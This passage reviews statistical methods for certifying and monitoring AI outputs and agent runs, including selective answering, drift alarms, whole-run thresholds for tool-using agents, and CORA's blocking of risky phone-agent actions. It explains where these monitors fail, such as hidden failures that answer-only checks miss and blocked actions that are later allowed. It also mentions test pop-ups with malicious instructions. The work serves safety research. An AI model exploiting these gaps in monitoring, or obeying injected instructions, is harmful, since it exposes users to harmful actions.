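CSA decides whether to release an answer and runs the check afterwards. In one timing test, the check took 59 microseconds, while generating the answer took about 17 seconds. With a check that fast, a hospital could run it first and withhold every answer that fails. On MedQA, that would release 68.5% of answers with no failures. At a 20% target, CSA released 39.4%, and 11.4% of those failed. (The benchmark checks compare answers with an answer key, which a system in real use would not have.)

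CSA is therefore useful mainly when the verdict comes after release, for example when a specialist reviews answers the next day. But it also needs verdicts on withheld answers. Without them, it can never move to a looser threshold, and a system that starts with no certified threshold would never release anything.

If checks are expensive, CSA can check a random sample of cases. When Khosravi and Huo checked only 10% of answers on a set of MATH problems, the first certificate took an average of 705 rounds instead of 70. The average final error rate was well below the 40% target, but the number of runs with violations rose from 1 in 20 to 6 in 20.

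### Raising an alarm

The realised selective risk can also hide a recent drop in accuracy. If 2% of the first 10,000 accepted answers are wrong and then 50% of the next 1,000 are wrong, the overall error rate is only 6.4%. To notice the change, a user needs a test designed to detect high risk rather than confirm low risk.

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) bet in the opposite direction, that the risk exceeds α. Their test multiplies wealth by 1 + b(loss − α), so errors increase it, and raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/δ. If the risk stays at or below α throughout, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however the data change.

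A threshold is not guaranteed to be safe just because it has raised no alarm. Timans and colleagues point out that a betting test can certify a threshold for the future only if the distribution stays the same, which is why CSA needs its assumption about drift. Their false-alarm limit also applies to each threshold separately, so it does not cover a user who keeps switching to whichever threshold has not yet raised an alarm.

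The test needs the true label after every decision. To monitor the selective risk of one threshold, however, a user can run it on accepted cases alone and needs labels only for those cases.

Detection time depends on the size of the violation and on the past record. With α = 10%, b = 0.5 and δ = 5%, an error multiplies wealth by 1.45 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.95. If 30% of accepted answers are wrong from the start, the alarm comes after about 40 cases. If 1,000 cases with a 5% error rate come first, wealth is so low by the time the rate rises to 30% that the alarm takes about 440 more cases.

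Timans and colleagues shorten this delay by betting nothing while the estimated risk is below the target and by using only a window of recent cases, although a short window makes false alarms more likely. They tested the method on images with a growing share of outliers, satellite photographs from later years, and a ship's turbine that slowly wore out. Their method gave the shortest delays among the methods that control false alarms. Watching the running average was often faster but raised too many false alarms.

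### Random audits and automatic responses

An alarm alone does not determine how to respond. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift2Act, a system that chooses a response. It monitors changes in the inputs and in the model's uncertainty, estimates the type of drift, and picks an action such as recalibrating or adapting the model. It also requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on their average loss. If the bound exceeds the target, the system abstains and schedules retraining or a return to an older model.

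The bound holds for any kind of drift because the audited cases are a random sample from the window. The main theorem bounds the risk over all cases in the window, and an extension covers selective risk. But the bound applies only to past cases, so if labels arrive 50 steps late, it doesn't cover the latest 50.

Drift2Act's formula requires many labels, although the method is supposed to need few. With a 20% target and δ = 5%, certifying the window at step 1,000 takes 371 audited cases if none are wrong, or 1,630 if 10% are. These numbers are high because the method divides δ over all time steps and all possible sample sizes.

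Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on three image streams, with labels delayed by 50 steps. It detected drift after 15 to 24 steps, before any label from the new period could have arrived, so the unlabelled signals must have triggered the detection. A version without the audits detected drift one step sooner on each stream.

With the audits, the risk exceeded the target on at most 1 step, compared with 7 to 11 without them. However, the paper also reports that the system took 58 to 88 steps after a drift to bring the risk back within the target. By the paper's definitions, each of those steps should count as a violation, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right.

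## How can a whole sequence of actions be accepted or stopped?

An AI agent may take several steps in one run, such as searching a database, doing a calculation and sending an email. If a run has ten independent steps and each fails 2% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A rule that limits each step's failure rate to 2% can therefore accept runs that go wrong almost one time in five.

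Steps in a real run are rarely independent. A wrong document in the first step may cause every later step to fail, so that all the failures fall in the same 2% of runs. If each step instead fails in different runs, 20% of runs contain a failure. From the error rates of the steps alone, we can only tell that the share of runs that contain a failure is between 2% and 20%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about confidence. Suppose each of two steps succeeds half the time, and the agent correctly reports 50% confidence in each. Multiplying these gives 25% confidence in the whole run. But if a single coin toss decides both steps, the run succeeds 50% of the time, and if the second step succeeds only when the first fails, the run never succeeds. This argument assumes that one failed step makes the whole run fail, but many agents can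 repeat a failed search.

Dividing the risk target among the steps is valid for any dependence between them, but it requires more calibration data. A 5% target split evenly over ten steps leaves 0.5% for each, and conformal risk control then needs at least 199 calibration cases per step before it can accept anything.

### One run as one case

A better solution is to treat each whole run as one case with one loss. The usual proof then applies as long as runs are exchangeable, however the steps within a run depend on each other. The drawback is that a ten-step run counts as one calibration case instead of ten.

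Each run also needs a single score, such as its highest step score, which is below a threshold exactly when every step score is. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses this score to check at each moment whether a robot is still in a familiar situation. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses it to flag failing runs of a two-armed robot, and warns that worn hardware or drifting sensors can make the threshold wrong.

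*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar alarm for language-model agents. A separate model scores each step, and a classifier estimates how much more typical the scores so far are of failing runs than of successful ones. The method records the highest estimate each successful calibration run reached and uses these to set a threshold that, with probability 1 − δ, at most a share α of successful runs will ever cross. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, this requires at least 45 successful calibration runs. On one dataset, stopping the flagged runs kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

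This limits false alarms but not missed failures. If the score could not distinguish failing runs from successful ones, the alarm would stop only about 5% of failing runs. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the user can calibrate on failed runs instead, which limits the share of failing runs that are accepted. If 20% of runs fail and at most 10% of those are accepted, the marginal accepted risk is at most 2%.

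### ToolChain-CRC

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, based for example on how well a document supports the answer or whether a tool returned an error. The score for the run is

1 − (1 − first score) × (1 − second score) × … × (1 − last score).

If retrieval has a score of 0.1, a tool call 0.2 and the answer 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.32. This would be the probability that at least one step fails if the steps were independent and the scores were accurate probabilities, but the guarantee requires neither condition.

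An audit of past runs determines which steps failed, and a run counts as a failure if any step did. The standard rule then sets the threshold on the run's score. A stopped run counts as zero loss, so the guarantee limits only the marginal accepted risk.

Because the run's score can never fall as steps are added, the system can check it after each step and stop the run as soon as the score crosses the threshold. Waiting until the end would give the same decision. But a stopped run counts as zero loss even if an earlier step has already sent an email to the wrong person.

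Opoku and Banahene also prove that checking only final answers can miss failures. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, the system accepts 30 with a visibly wrong answer and another 70 whose answer looks fine but rests on the wrong document. The risk from visible errors is 3%, while the full risk is 10%. In general, the full risk is the visible risk plus the share of runs that the system accepts with only a hidden failure, and limiting the visible risk does not limit that share.

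Strictly, only the loss has to cover the earlier steps, though they conclude that the score must. If the audit counts hidden failures, conformal risk control limits the full risk even when the score is based only on the final answer, but it may have to stop many more runs. A user who cares only whether the answer is correct can leave hidden failures out.

### Drift and alarms during a run

ToolChain-CRC handles changing tools or questions by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones. The guaranteed upper bound on the risk then becomes α plus L times the distance between the current runs and the weighted calibration runs. The bound assumes that the risk changes by at most L per unit of distance. This assumption fails if the chosen features miss a new kind of error.

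Neither L nor the distance is known. Opoku and Banahene estimate L from the 90th percentile of changes in past data, so larger changes are possible. They estimate the distance from the difference between averages, which can be zero even when the two groups of runs differ. In their audit, the median total allowance for drift and sampling error was 67.5 percentage points, against a target of 8%. The observed risk was only 0.3%, but the system accepted just 2.3% of runs, so the marginal accepted risk could not have exceeded 2.3% however bad those runs were.

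ToolChain-CRC also has a betting-type alarm that can stop a run early. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most δ, provided that during acceptable operation its statistic is not expected to grow at any step, whatever happened in earlier steps. The statistic uses the actual loss at each step, which is often known only after the run. Using a risk score instead would require a further assumption about how large the scores are in acceptable runs.

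### Simulated and live tests

Every test in the table had an 8% target, and the tasks became harder partway through. The figures are marginal accepted risks after the change. The first two rows are averages over 20 simulations. The next two use scripted agents and passages from SQuAD, a public set of reading questions.

| Test | Final answer only | Whole run, fixed threshold | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
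| Simulated tool chain | 11.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 10.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| SQuAD retrieval | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SQuAD question answering | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Live agent | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

In the first four tests, scoring the whole run produced almost all of the improvement, and the drift weights added little. In the live test, the fixed threshold missed the target by a wide margin, and only the full method met it.

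The "live" agent really searched SQuAD passages and called a counting tool, but it contained no language model. After the change, retrieval failed in 91.4% of tasks. ToolChain-CRC stopped 86.4% of runs and accepted the other 13.6%. Accepted failures were 5.5% of all runs, or about 40% of the accepted ones. The score still ranked runs well, since at most 8.6% of all runs could have succeeded and accepted successes were 8.1% of all runs.

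The drift theorem probably does not cover this result. It requires the calibration risk to be below the target by a margin that depends on the effective sample size, which averaged 321. With 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 5%, that margin would be 10.9 percentage points. This is larger than the 8% target, so the system would have had to stop every run.

Good scores for language-model agents may be harder to find. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs.

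### Deciding before the series ends

Some systems make one decision but can choose when to make it. For example, a time series classifier can answer as soon as it is confident enough instead of waiting for all the data. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to limit the accuracy lost by answering early. The loss is 1 if the model is wrong when it stops but would have been right after the full series, and 0 otherwise.

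The simplest version uses the same confidence threshold at every time step. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the highest threshold and lowers it until the exact binomial test fails. The average loss, called the accuracy gap, is then at most α with probability 1 − δ. But this average can be low even when the series that stop first have many errors, because those that run to the end have no gap.

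Ringel and colleagues therefore limit the gap among all series that have stopped by time t, for every t at once. This takes a separate threshold for each time, and trying every combination would be impossible. Their algorithm splits the calibration set in two:

1. On the first half, it goes through the times in order. At each one it picks the lowest threshold that keeps the observed gap among the series stopped so far within α.
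2. On the second half, it first allows stopping only at the last time, then also at the one before, and so on backwards. At each stage it tests the gap for every time from the earliest allowed stop onwards, and it ends at the first failed test.

A stage passes only if all its tests pass, so each test can use the full δ, as in ordinary fixed-sequence testing. The proof requires the series to be independent and drawn from the same distribution.

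The next table compares the methods for α = 10% and δ = 1%, averaged over 100 random splits.

| Dataset | Gap in earliest 20%: one threshold | Gap in earliest 20%: two-stage | Share of series read: one threshold | Share of series read: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiselac (land cover) | 8.1% | 6.4% | 20.9% | 21.5% |
| ElectricDevices | 11.7% | 3.0% | 47.1% | 55.2% |
| PenDigits | 8.6% | 4.9% | 44.6% | 56.7% |
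| Crop | 17.1% | 5.7% | 58.0% | 45.0% |
| WalkingSittingStanding | 0.4% | 3.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |

On Crop and WalkingSittingStanding, the two-stage method stopped sooner than a single threshold despite its stronger guarantee, because it could set a different threshold at each time. It was much slower on a reading test, where the Vicuna-13B language model answered multiple-choice questions about long texts. The model read 83% of the text on average, compared with 48% under a single threshold, but the single threshold let the gap among early answers exceed 10%.

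The guarantee is relative to the model's accuracy on the full series. On Crop, the model was right 67.3% of the time with the full series and 64.2% with early stopping, so about a third of its answers were wrong either way.

### Blocking single actions on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to each action of an agent that operates a phone. Before the agent taps, types or swipes, a trained model called the Guardian scores the risk of that action, so tapping "Cancel" and tapping "Confirm Transfer" on the same screen can get different scores. If the score is above the threshold, a second model, the Diagnostician, chooses whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent reconsider.

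The calibration limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% target as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but that would be a limit on selective risk. The limit also applies per action, so with a 5% target, ten independent actions could have a 40% chance of including a harmful one. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps from one task in the same part of the data, which prevents leaks between calibration and testing but does not make successive steps exchangeable.

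CORA was tested on 150 tasks designed to provoke harm, for example through pop-ups with malicious instructions. The last column shows what the paper calls the "Goal Achievement Rate", although its appendix defines this as the share of actions executed.

| Agent | Harmful and executed, share of all actions | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 37.5% |
| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 44.4% |
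| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 47.5% |
| AutoGLM with a language model as critic | 4.30% | 46.5% |
| CORA, built on AutoGLM | 4.37% | 79.8% |

CORA's harm rate was slightly higher than AutoGLM's alone, but CORA executed many more actions, so a smaller share of its executed actions was probably harmful. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper's figures for them do not match its own formulas. On 20 harmless tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, CORA completed 8, AutoGLM 6 and GPT-5 mini 11. The difference between CORA and AutoGLM could easily be due to chance.

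In a separate test on 1,075 actions with a 5% target, the calibrated threshold let through 90.0% of actions, and harmful executed actions made up 2.4% of all actions. But when Feng and colleagues compared versions of the Diagnostician at the same threshold, the full system executed 93.3% of actions and had a harm rate of 5.7%. The rate probably exceeded the target because the Diagnostician let some blocked actions go ahead. The calibration counts every blocked action as harmless, so it does not cover what happens after the block.

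### When the rule changes the runs

When CORA blocks a tap, the agent tries something else and reaches screens it would not otherwise have seen. Logs collected under one threshold therefore don't represent the runs that a different threshold would produce.

This problem arises when the agent continues after an intervention, for example by retrieving another document. ToolChain-CRC allows this, but its theorem assumes that the underlying run stays the same at every threshold. The problem does not arise if the system only accepts or rejects finished runs, because the threshold then has no effect on what the agent does. It also does not arise if the system ends a run for good at the first high score, because the logs of complete runs already contain everything up to that point.

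Loosening a threshold is especially hard. If the old rule always blocked a certain action, the logs contain no run in which the agent took it, so no reweighting can show what would have happened next.

Other people and machines may react to the rule as well. If a self-driving car starts keeping a larger distance, nearby drivers will behave differently, and the data used to choose that distance will be out of date. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) deal with it by widening the safety margin at each update. If errors stay below 0.5 metres in 95% of runs under the current controller, and the next controller can increase them by at most 0.1 metres, a margin of 0.6 metres still covers 95%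 of runs. The 0.1-metre bound is difficult to establish. Some other methods don't need such a bound but, according to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), guarantee only that the updates eventually settle down or that the long-run average is right.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, change an acceptance threshold in small steps. The user starts with the safest setting, collects cases under it and moves to the loosest setting for which

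average loss + sampling margin + guard × change in threshold ≤ α.

The process then repeats with new cases. Suppose the target is 5%, the loss at the looser setting would be 2.5% on the current cases, and the sampling margin is 1 point. With a guard of 0.2, loosening the threshold by 0.05 adds another point. The total is 4.5%, which is below the target, so the change is allowed. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting used has a risk of at most α.

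The guard must exceed the fastest rate at which changing the threshold can shift the distribution of losses, and the user has to judge that rate from knowledge of the field. The method also needs labels for cases that the current setting rejects. For example, a bank that starts by refusing every loan couldn't use the method, because it would never find out who would have repaid.

### Calibrating a changed policy

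*Conformal Policy Control* relies on the fact that an agent's designers often know exactly how a change will alter its choices, even if they don't know the consequences. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method takes a safe policy, whose risk is already within the target, and a new policy trained to perform better. It limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under the safe policy.

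For each action, the method takes the smaller of the new probability and β times the safe probability, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose there are three possible actions and β is 2.

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Combined policy | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 33.3% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 33.3% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 33.3% | 12% |

The risk is 2.3% under the safe policy, 7.8% under the new one and 5% under the combination. In practice, the agent can draw an action from the new policy, sometimes reject it, and draw again. Here it would always keep A and B but keep C only a third of the time.

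The chances of harm are unknown, so the method estimates the risk from the safe policy's logs. It weights each logged action by its probability under the combined policy divided by its probability when the log was made. It starts with a small limit β and raises it step by step, stopping before the weighted loss, plus an allowance for the new case, would exceed α.

Choosing β from these logs could favour a value whose risk looks too low by chance, and the risk need not be monotone in β. The theorem therefore limits the expected loss to α plus an extra term that depends on how stable β is when one calibration case is replaced. If the replacement changes β by 2% on average, the extra term is 1.9 percentage points for a 5% target and a maximum loss of 1. The other main assumptions are that the safe policy is safe, that all policies give some probability to the same actions, and that the mix of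 situations stays the same. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover.

The first experiment tested a related method for non-monotone losses on false claims in medical answers. The method kept the share of false claims within the target and retained at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test*, often many more. The other two experiments tested policy control itself. When a model chose its own training examples from three datasets, policy control kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% target while prediction errors fell, in some cases to lower levels than without the constraint.

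In the last experiment, a small language model designed sequences for an artificial test that imitates protein engineering. Without control, the share of unusable sequences rose above 80%. Limits of more than 60% on that share kept it down and slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Limits this high would be far too loose for an agent that handles payments.

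None of these experiments involved tool-using agents, whose runs would be harder to reweight. A run's weight is the product of the probability ratios at its steps. If each of ten actions is 1.5 times as likely under the new policy, the run has a weight of about 58. With 1,000 calibration runs and a 5% target, one new run of that weight would exceed the risk budget by itself.
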